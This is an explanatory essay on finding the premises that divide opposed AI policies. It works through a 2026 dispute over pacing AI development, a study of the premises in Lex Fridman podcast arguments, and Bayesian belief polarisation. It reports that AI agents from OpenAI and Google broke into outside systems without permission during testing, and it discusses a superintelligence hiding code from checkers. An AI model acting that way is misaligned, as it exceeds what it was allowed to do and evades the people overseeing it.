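# How the same facts about AI support opposed policies, and how to find the premise that divides them

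## One set of incidents, several policies: the dispute of September 2026

People who agree about what an AI system has done often disagree about what to do next. Two readers who both accept the same incident report can reach opposite policies, one asking developers to slow down and the other asking them to press on. They differ in their further assumptions about how soon AI will be much more capable, how likely a catastrophe is, what rivals will do, and who has to prove their case before anyone acts. People often leave these assumptions unstated in public argument. The first step in finding the one that divides them is to state the dispute plainly.

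For about a week in September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies, the American president and a number of investors argued in public over whether to slow AI development. They were all reacting to the same events.

### The incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several laboratories got into outside computer systems without permission, and the companies disclosed it. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself over many steps.) In the most serious case, a large group of agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, granted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that no one came to harm and that the economic damage was minimal. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at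 Anthropic. OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks in August, according to *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* ("After the crazy weekend"), a report by the Israeli news outlet ynet.

### A week of replies

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly and gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI now helped to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and no better behaved.

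His plan had three parts. Each frontier company, one whose models are among the world's most capable, would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for anyone else.

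Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and then explained his position in a long post, which The Free Press Journal covered in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also voiced support, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Associated Press, 2026).

Objections came just as fast. On Sunday, President Donald Trump dismissed the idea to reporters at his resort in Ireland. Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) covers the exchange, and Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, quotes it at more length. On Monday, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone before a conference audience. *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), in the Chinese state-aligned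 paper Global Times, quotes Trump's remarks on that call from NBC News. Huang gave his own view on Tuesday at a conference in San Francisco, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays the Guardian's account.

Three others took different positions. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote a long post to Amodei and Altman, which appears in Townhall's conservative opinion piece *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, made four points against the whole discussion, and *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* ("A blazing row over whether AI should brake"; 母, 2026) sets out each of them. George Kurtz, who runs the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, gave an interview to CNBC, which another report by Asianet Newsable (2026) covered. By Wednesday Mark Zuckerberg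 of Meta had rejected a coordinated slowdown, for reasons given in Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026).

Cut down to a conclusion and a reason, the September positions look like this.

| Who | Conclusion | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the frontier together: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | AI is speeding up its own development, and a more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage" | Amodei |
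| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pace, do not stop: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'" | "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" | The Free Press Journal |
| Donald Trump | Do not slow | "whoever wins AI wins"; of AI taking over, "The whole thing is a hoax" | Asianet Newsable; Global Times |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Do not slow: "Run as fast as you can" | "The market forces are already there"; innovation and safety go together | Slashdot; Huamani |
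| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Let each laboratory set its own pace | "Every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" to train safely | Huamani |
| David Sacks, presidential adviser | Laboratories that are worried should slow themselves: "go ahead" | "You guys are the frontier", so nobody else's permission is necessary | Townhall |
| Michael Burry, investor | There is no real AI to slow | Large language models are not AI and will not become AGI; slowing helps companies already in the lead | 母 |
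| George Kurtz, CrowdStrike | Slowing would leave the existing danger in place | "The genie's out of the bottle" | Asianet Newsable |

Amodei, Altman and Huang had all spoken again by early December. In September, Amodei had mostly asked companies to coordinate, with the government's help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), dated November, he went further and called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Huang told Congress that America "must win the global AI competition", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). The same article quotes a November interview in which Altman said that some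 things would go wrong but that the overall trend was hugely valuable. That remark neither repeats nor withdraws his support for pacing. The positions of Trump, Zuckerberg, Sacks, Burry and Kurtz date from September and may have changed since.

Second-hand accounts of an argument can leave out important reasons, as the Los Angeles Times did with Amodei's November argument against a pause. The newspaper gave his ground as the need to stay ahead of China. Amodei himself gave three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He attached a condition to the last, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who read only the newspaper would miss this ground, the only one for which Amodei had said what would change his policy.

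### Facts, premises and other terms

To analyze a dispute, we can define a fact as a claim about what has happened that both sides accept and that a record can confirm. One example is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Agreement alone is not enough, because both sides can make the same mistake.

A premise is a claim that an argument relies on to reach its conclusion, whether or not anyone states it. Kurtz, for example, pointed out that models capable of dangerous behaviour are already in circulation. That fact alone doesn't settle how fast companies should build new ones. Anyone who uses his remark to argue against a slowdown must also assume that new models would not make matters much worse, and that claim is far more open to challenge than the first.

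Premises come in several kinds, and the evidence that could settle a disagreement depends on the kind. A forecast premise is about what will happen, as when Sacks wrote that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. A causal premise is about what causes what. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), they would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Zuckerberg relies on a different causal premise, that customers avoid agents which ignore instructions and companies face liability for harm, so each laboratory has reason to be safe without any agreement.

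Forecasts and causal premises are easy to confuse in speech. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead", Sacks said of China in a CBS interview, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The sentence is phrased as a forecast, but it matters only if a pause would change who leads, which is a causal claim. Waiting is enough to check a plain forecast, but checking a causal premise also requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

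Amodei's causal premise also explains a change in his policy. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little from them about AI that could. He compared the exercise to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He still believes extra time is worth having only if researchers can use it, but he now thinks the models are good enough to learn from.

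A value premise is a claim about what is good or bad, or about what people owe to whom. Altman told interviewers that weekend that even a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome was unacceptable, ynet reported. The 10% is a probability, so evidence bears on it. "Unacceptable" is a judgment about what benefits could justify such a risk, and no investigation of the Hugging Face attack could confirm or refute it. Somebody else might agree that the risk is 10% and still accept it for the cures that AI could bring. Those cures matter to Amodei too, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

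A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. In the same essay he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. These timelines differ by a factor of ten, so a listener learns very little from hearing that somebody "has short timelines" unless the speaker names the capability.

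Burry's first point was that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are not AI and will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but here it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Even if Burry is right, a swarm that was very good at breaking into computers but bad at most other work could build the botnet that Amodei fears without being AGI. It also makes no difference to Hugging Face whether the software that attacked it counts as AI. Burry's point weakens the arguments for slowing down that depend on AI overtaking people in general, but it does not weaken Amodei's most immediate worry.

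Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, had something of this order in mind when he warned that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. The botnet would not be an existential catastrophe, because societies recover from disasters of its size. Amodei puts its cost at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, which is on the scale of a severe recession, although he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI gains power without the necessary guardrails. Trump's charge of a hoax was about existential catastrophe. His posts aimed it at the idea that AI could "take over, consume, and destroy the World", as Asianet Newsable quoted him. Amodei could therefore be right about the botnet even if Trump is right about that idea.

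### Setting out a dispute

The first step is to list the facts that both sides accept. Both could accept much of what Amodei wrote about the incidents: the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, more than one company had this kind of trouble, and the damage was small. His description of the swarm as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" does not belong on the list, because it interprets the behaviour. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, mentions two readings in circulation. The hacks might represent autonomous behaviour from an uncontrollable technology, or ordinary negligence across an industry. He sets the question aside as irrelevant to his point about the timing of Amodei's essay. It matters a good deal for the choice of policy, since negligence calls for better security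 and management, whereas an uncontrollable technology is a reason to build less of it for a while.

Amodei's claim that AI has sped up its own development is the second to come off the list, for a different reason. It rests partly on what Anthropic and other companies see inside their laboratories, and Sacks replied that he did not see what they saw. He did not call the claim false, and he said he would support a decision to slow down if the unreleased models were that frightening. But a claim that one side cannot inspect is not common ground, even if it is true, so this one belongs among the premises. Because recursive self-improvement is the first of Amodei's two reasons, the shared facts cover only the second. Even there, they cover the attack itself but not his view of what a stronger swarm would do.

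Once the facts are established, each policy has to be stated precisely enough for somebody to adopt or refuse it, including who acts, what they do, who can compel them, and when it ends. "Slow down" leaves out all four, and people who endorsed it in September meant different things. Amodei wanted capabilities to improve more slowly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk posted that Amodei was right, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do nothing about a swarm that escapes during a test, before any release, as OpenAI's agents did.

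Amodei didn't give a rate in his September plan either. The analyst Gene Munster guessed that the proposal amounted to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200, and nothing in its three steps rules that out. Altman's version comes closest to being checkable, because OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a step is safe to take, before any large training run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities markedly. He also said that OpenAI should slow or stop if alignment, safety and monitoring could no longer stay ahead of capabilities.

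Trump's position is the hardest to state as a policy. Asianet Newsable reported that he conceded some guardrails might be necessary but also said the industry was already sufficiently regulated. The closest policy a government could carry out is for Washington to back no law or agreement whose purpose is to slow AI. Trump might not accept that wording, so a fair account of the dispute has to label it as a reconstruction. Burry and Kurtz can't be assigned a policy even by reconstruction. Burry gave a view of the technology and a suspicion about commercial motives, while Kurtz gave a view of the threat and could consistently favour both slower development and stronger defences. Both men contribute premises to the dispute, and it would be a mistake to count them as opponents of pacing.

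Pacing and stopping are different policies. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and Altman said much the same. So when Sacks told CBS that pausing all development would let China race ahead, he was answering a policy that neither of them had proposed. Some people do want a full stop. Sacks attributed "shut it all down" to Senator Bernie Sanders, and Alberto found readers of Amodei's essay who thought pacing nowhere near enough. Amodei therefore had opponents on two sides, and an argument that works against one side may not work against the other. The objection about China applies to pacing only if a partial slowdown would also give up the American lead, which Amodei denies.

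The last check is whether the policies exclude each other. If both parties could accept a single course of action, they disagree about something narrower than they think.

Amodei and Sacks do not disagree about whether Anthropic and OpenAI may each choose to slow down on its own. Sacks had told them to go ahead, and Altman had said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it began. Sacks rejects the terms that might come with a slowdown: a suspension of antitrust law, a regulatory approval process, and evaluators who police competitors that are not even at the frontier. Amodei asks for at least some of this, since he wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and to support joint limits on progress.

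Zuckerberg holds much the same position. He wrote that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do likewise, and he called independent evaluators best practice. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, went a little further and said that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling" as Meta neared the frontier, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. A company that waits for alignment before it scales is in effect pacing itself. Zuckerberg objects to doing so by common agreement. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, similarly supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves.

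All three, then, seem to oppose a slowdown but reject only a particular answer to the question of who decides. Others proposed different answers. Musk suggested that competitors review one another's models for a week or two, because he thought officials lack the technical understanding. Hassabis proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry and modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Nadella wanted broad representation from countries, companies and universities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected from the opposite direction to Sacks. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and for that reason did not want the industry, including Amodei, to regulate itself. Sorting these people by whether they favor slowing would put Karpf on Amodei's side and Zuckerberg on the other, and would miss what each of them was arguing about.

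Even Huang has a condition under which he would stop. In San Francisco, 母 reported, he said that companies should run ahead as fast as they can and pause if they feel out of control or think the product unsafe. He and Amodei differ partly on timing, because Amodei wants to slow down before a company sees that something is wrong, based on what he expects to happen. They also differ on law. Huang said in September that no new laws or regulations were needed, while by November Amodei was asking for a statute that included speed limits.

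Amodei's plan conflicts with Trump's position, but less than the language used in September suggested. The plan's joint limits need government support because some of the coordination they would require is legally difficult, and Trump had refused to slow down. Other parts of the plan fared better. In November, Amodei credited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he praised the administration for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

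Two incompatible policies remain. Amodei supports a United States law that limits how fast frontier companies may increase the capabilities of their models. Huang opposes such a law and would have each company set its own pace and stop when it judges its own product unsafe. Sacks also opposes the law, though he is content for worried companies to slow themselves down. Zuckerberg's argument from incentives also weighs against a law, but he has not taken a position on legislation.

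## Writing out each side's argument and sorting its premises

Amodei wants a law that limits how fast frontier companies improve their models, and Huang does not. An analyst can find out why by writing out each man's argument as a list of separate claims and comparing the lists.

The analyst should start with the policy, list every reason the person gave for it, and ask whether those reasons, if all true, would be enough to support it. Usually they would not, because people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. The analyst should then add the weakest claim that would complete the argument. Zuckerberg's argument from customers and liability, for instance, counts against a joint slowdown only if these pressures are strong enough to prevent the harms that matter, including damage larger than any company could pay for. "Markets prevent all harm" would also complete the argument, but Zuckerberg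 never said that, and refuting it would not refute his argument.

The next step is to label each premise by type. Besides forecast, causal and value premises, it helps to identify factual and definitional ones. A factual premise is a claim about what is or was true. Unlike a shared fact, it may be believed by only one side. A definitional premise is a claim about what a word covers, such as Burry's statement that large language models are not AI. Measurement might settle a disagreement about facts, and agreeing on wording might settle one about definitions, but a disagreement about values may call for bargaining.

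The next step is to mark each place where the lists contain claims that one person could not consistently hold together. A difference in emphasis doesn't count. The last step is to separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the two people settled some other disagreement. Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will soon replace most office workers, and also about whether governments should plan now for mass unemployment. The first disagreement is the root, because settling it would probably settle the second.

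### The procedure applied to 493 podcast episodes

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), the business-school researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong had language models carry out this procedure on a large scale. They used the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, except two that were unavailable. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Most are interviews of two to three hours, many with AI researchers, executives and critics.

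Models first summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately listed the guest's conclusions, the premises behind each, and how the premises fitted together. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two lists with the source and produced a final list. To find unstated premises, the researchers assumed that each guest meant the argument to be coherent, and had the models add any premises it needed to be coherent.

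This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, each typically supported by about five premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises and forecasts, but left unstated about a third of their causal premises, 40% of their definitions and 43% of their value premises. Someone who relies only on what people say will therefore collect nearly all their facts but miss much of what connects those facts to the conclusion.

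Koçak and colleagues then compared opponents' arguments on three topics: existential risk, jobs, and AI in human relationships, such as chatbot companions. For existential risk, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions, and in 82% of the pairs the answer was no. In those pairs, they used the models to find incompatible premises, label each conflict by type, and check whether resolving another conflict would also resolve it.

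An argument with many factual premises offers more chances to disagree about facts, so a raw count of conflicts would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the two arguments. The table shows the share of premises in parentheses.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | AI and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
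| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causal premises and forecasts. People most often supported their views with factual premises, but these accounted for less than a fifth of what divided them.

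The debate about jobs depended even more on forecasts, above all on whether new technology will keep creating jobs to replace those it destroys. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected machines to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would spread widely and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. They also disagreed about values, including what society owes people who lose from a change that benefits people on average.

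Values and definitions seem to matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better at once. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest her measurements, but he valued contact with real people more. This debate supplied only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, however, and the higher shares for values and definitions could be due to chance. The first version of *Why They Disagree*, from December 2025, covered only existential risk and jobs, and reported no significant disagreement over moral values in either. The relationships debate, which was added later, suggests that this result may not hold for every dispute about AI.

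Two doctoral students checked part of the work behind the percentages. They reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries, found nothing fabricated, and accepted 196 without reservation. Their review supports the lists of premises, but they did not check the later stages, in which models located the conflicts, labeled them and picked out the roots. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude had both found 74% of the conflicts on the final list, and both matched the final decision about what was a root 73% of the time. The gaps between roots and premises are too large to be explained by which conclusions happened to be in the sample, but resampling would not remove an error that all the models share.

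A disagreement can also carry a different label from the premises that make it up. The economist Paul Krugman's view that robots are not going to take all our jobs was counted as a factual premise, but his disagreement about it with the investor Kai-Fu Lee was counted as a forecast. Each such case moves a disagreement from the factual row to another row, so part of the fall from 38.6% to 19.0% may come from labeling. Koçak and colleagues publish only six comparisons in full, too few to estimate how large that part is.

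The material has limits. All the speakers were guests on one host's podcast, which leans towards science and technology, and what people say in an interview may not be what persuaded them. For the dispute over pacing, the most important limit is that most of these conclusions are opinions about risk. "The danger is overstated" can follow from facts, forecasts and causal claims alone, but "Congress should pass a speed limit" also needs at least one premise about what is worth doing. We should therefore expect values to play a larger part in disputes over policy than the existential-risk column suggests. The comparison of Altman and Dalio fits that expectation, since Dalio concluded that society must treat job losses as an emergency, and two of the pair's four root disagreements were about values.

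### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

One published comparison pairs Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies whether people could control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They appeared on separate episodes. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that the control problem can't be solved in the long run because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

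LeCun's fifteen premises deal with three dangers, and most concern a rogue superintelligence. He expected AI to improve in small steps, starting from systems about as smart as a cat, which would let builders add guardrails as they went. Engineers made turbojets safe this way, by refining designs over decades. He saw no reason for anyone to build in a drive to dominate, thought designers could include an explicit rule to obey humans, and expected good systems to be available to fight rogue ones. On biological weapons, he said language models added little to what a search engine offers and that building a weapon takes hands-on expertise. On persuasion, he expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks spam.

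Yampolskiy's eight premises form a single argument. A perpetual motion machine is impossible, and permanent control of a superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine". That control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. No complex software has ever done that. Yampolskiy left this premise unstated, and the models supplied it. Mathematical proofs about software come close to certainty but don't reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody is checking. Such systems will keep improving and will encounter malevolent people, and there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

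The models found seven conflicts between the two lists.

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually | Systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malevolent people | Forecast | Root |
| Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones | Existential risks allow no second chance | Causal | Root |
| Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs | Existential risks allow no second chance | Factual | Root |
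| Builders can add guardrails step by step | Safety would require bug-free software for a century or more | Causal | Derivative |
| Designers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Proofs about software never reach certainty | Factual | Derivative |
| Better systems are more controllable | A self-modifying system can keep code out of sight | Causal | Derivative |
| AI is like the turbojet | Safe AI is like a perpetual motion machine | Causal | Derivative |

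Eight of LeCun's premises are not in the table, including everything he said about weapons and personal assistants. He and Yampolskiy could agree completely about biological weapons and be no closer to agreeing about control.

In the models' sorting, all four derivative conflicts depend on the one about gradual emergence. Checking by hand casts doubt on this. AI could improve gradually and also come to modify itself, so the two claims in the top row are not clearly incompatible. If Yampolskiy granted that superintelligence will arrive slowly, he could still say that proofs never reach certainty and that no complex program stays free of bugs for a century, so most of the supposedly derivative conflicts would remain. The sorting seems to combine two questions, how fast AI will improve and whether step-by-step engineering still works on a system that can rewrite itself. The engineering question,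 which is causal, looks like the real root. Anyone who uses a model to sort an argument should repeat this test by granting one side's claim and working out what the other side could still say.

The two conclusions also use different standards. A risk can be manageable even if nobody can guarantee safety forever, as with air travel. Whether "manageable" is good enough when everyone could die depends on how much risk a person thinks is acceptable. A judgment about acceptable risk is a value premise, and neither list contains one.

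### Whether the method misses values

One objection to this approach is that people rarely spell out their values, so an analysis of text may mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. They used the models to look for unstated premises as well as stated ones, and they did find disagreements over values in the debate about relationships. They also cite a separate study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought opposing experts together for months and likewise traced most of their disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs.

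The case of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows the weakness of the first reply. Koçak and colleagues write that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is surely right, but the extracted arguments contain no value premise, stated or unstated. The models supply a missing premise only when the conclusion would not follow without it, and a conclusion about the size of a risk can follow without any premise about values. If LeCun would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and Yampolskiy would not, this method could not detect the difference. The second reply is stronger, because people who talk for months can ask each other directly about such differences. For a dispute over policy, the analyst has to write in the value premises and ask whether each side would accept the wording.

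### Amodei and Huang by hand

On 15 September, Amodei and Huang spoke one after the other at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco. 정 (2026) compares their reasons in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* ("Pacing AI" versus "solving it with technology"). That article, Amodei's essay and Huang's other statements that week contain enough to fill in both lists. Neither man stated the premises marked "reconstructed", and either might want to reword them.

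| Premise | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei: a law should limit how fast capabilities grow** | | |
| AI now speeds up its own development | Factual | Stated |
| In 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over the internet | Forecast | Stated |
| An extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk | Causal | Stated |
| Commercial competition can make the risks worse | Causal | Stated |
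| Companies will not slow down enough unless a law binds them all | Causal | Reconstructed |
| The added safety is worth a delay in AI's benefits | Value | Reconstructed |
| **Huang: no such law; each company sets its own pace** | | |
| Market forces already keep companies in check | Causal | Stated |
| With enough testing, companies can be both fast and safe | Causal | Stated |
| Companies do not ship unsafe products | Factual | Stated |
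| The chance that AI ends the world by 2030 is zero | Forecast | Stated |
| A company that is losing control will notice in time to stop | Forecast | Reconstructed |
| American prosperity is worth pursuing | Value | Reconstructed |

Amodei's list needs the premise about a binding law because his stated reasons only support slowing down. In September he wrote that laws take time and that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. If voluntary standards were enough, a law would be unnecessary, so by November he must have thought they were not.

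Huang's list has no premise about China because he did not argue from a race when CBS News asked him whether a slowdown might affect America's position against China. He replied that the country should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. His later testimony to Congress did invoke global competition. The premise about prosperity comes from a remark in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* that everybody expects the industry to help make America as prosperous as possible. The remark describes what people expect, but it supports going fast only if prosperity is worth having.

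Huang's 0%, the most quotable item in either list, does not conflict with anything in the other. The botnet that Amodei forecasts would not end the world, so somebody could expect it and still agree with Huang about 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treats the zero as a hardening of Huang's position, because he had earlier said that companies should pause or pace themselves if they felt out of control. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* ("Nvidia's CEO puts the call on speaker for hundreds to hear") dates the conference where he made the earlier remark to 14 September, which puts the two remarks four days apart, not weeks apart as Dina says.

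The premise about unsafe products doesn't contradict Amodei either, but it leaves Huang's argument incomplete. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was any product to ship. Google has since confirmed that its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security evaluation, though Google says it halted each intrusion once it recognized that the systems were real. A rule against shipping unsafe products would not have prevented these incidents. Huang's other rule, that a company should pause if it feels out of control, could cover a test, but only if the company notices in time, so the list needs the premise that it will.

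Three disagreements about causes or forecasts remain. Amodei thinks safety work needs more time than fast progress allows, while Huang calls safety an engineering problem and denies that companies must slow down to solve it. Amodei thinks competition pushes companies towards recklessness, while Huang thinks the market restrains them. They also differ on timing, because only Huang trusts companies to foresee problems.

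We can find the root disagreements by granting Huang each claim in turn. If enough testing really does keep AI safe at any speed, then companies will also see trouble coming, and Amodei gains very little from the extra year. So the disagreement about noticing trouble in time follows from the one about speed. The disagreement about competition is separate, because good tests don't help if a company in a hurry skips them or ignores the results. And even if the market gives every company a strong reason to be careful, a careful company can still fail when nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe. The two root disagreements are therefore both causal, one about whether developing AI faster makes it less safe and the other about whether competition makes companies more or less careful.

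As written, the value premises do not conflict. Amodei also wants prosperity, and Huang says that safety comes first. Because Huang denies that speed reduces safety, he never has to choose between safety and growth, and his argument relies on a value that almost everybody shares. If he came to believe that speed does reduce safety, he would have to say how much risk he would accept for how much growth, and his values might then conflict with Amodei's. Amodei has tried to make that choice easier. He said in San Francisco that people are getting only 5–10% of the potential value from existing AI, so its use could keep spreading while new models arrive more slowly. If he is right, pacing would delay fewer benefits than it seems, and someone who cares about growth as much as Huang does could support it.

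The public record contains a little evidence on both roots. On speed and safety, OpenAI acknowledged that week that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. This supports Amodei's position, and it carries some weight because OpenAI earns money from more capable models, but Altman was not neutral, since he had already endorsed pacing. On competition, Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model supports Huang's position. How strongly it does so depends on how often companies with similar doubts went ahead anyway, and companies have little reason to publicize those cases.

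## Why the same evidence can leave two readers further apart

Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model supports Huang's view only if a careless industry would have been less likely than a careful one to make that decision. In general, the strength of evidence for a claim depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Bayes' rule expresses this comparison in numbers. It also shows that people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, even if they agree completely about how strong it is.

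### Bayes' rule in odds

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or one chance that the claim is true to three that it is false.

Odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

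A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. An incident then occurs that both consider three times as likely if such a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first person's odds rise from 1:3 to 3:3, which is 50%. The second person's odds rise from 1:999 to 3:999, which is about 0.3%. Both tripled their odds, but the gap between their estimates grew from 24.9 percentage points to 49.7.

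The first person's odds are still 333 times the second person's, as they were before the incident, even though an onlooker might conclude that it had polarized them. They agree about the incident, and their disagreement comes entirely from what they believed beforehand, so arguing over the incident will not help. More evidence would eventually help. If further independent incidents of the same strength followed, the gap between their probabilities would peak at about 89 percentage points after the fourth, and after the tenth both people would be above 98%. Real incidents are seldom independent, however. Several break-ins that share one cause, such as a badly isolated test environment, count for much less than the same number with separate causes.

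No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Taken literally, Huang's 0% for AI ending the world by 2030 is such a prior. He may have meant only a very small number, which evidence could still raise. Someone who starts at 0.1% would pass 50% after seven such incidents.

Two people with the same prior can move in opposite directions if they disagree about whether the incident supports the claim. Suppose both start at 10%, or odds of 1:9. One thinks the incident is three times as probable if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 3:9, or 25%. The other thinks it is three times as probable if the claim is false, a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which lowers the odds to 1:27, or 3.6%.

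### When opposite conclusions are rational

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can diverge after seeing the same evidence if they hold different background beliefs about what else would produce it. Psychologists have often treated this kind of divergence as plainly irrational.

Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob agree that white is ahead. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he favors Jones. Suppose the stronger player is ahead at this stage three times out of four. For Alice, the position is then three times as probable if Smith is stronger as if Jones is, and for Bob it is a third as probable. If both had started with a 10% chance that Smith was stronger,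 Alice would now be at 25% and Bob at 3.6%. Neither has reasoned badly, and either could end the dispute by asking Smith which color he is playing.

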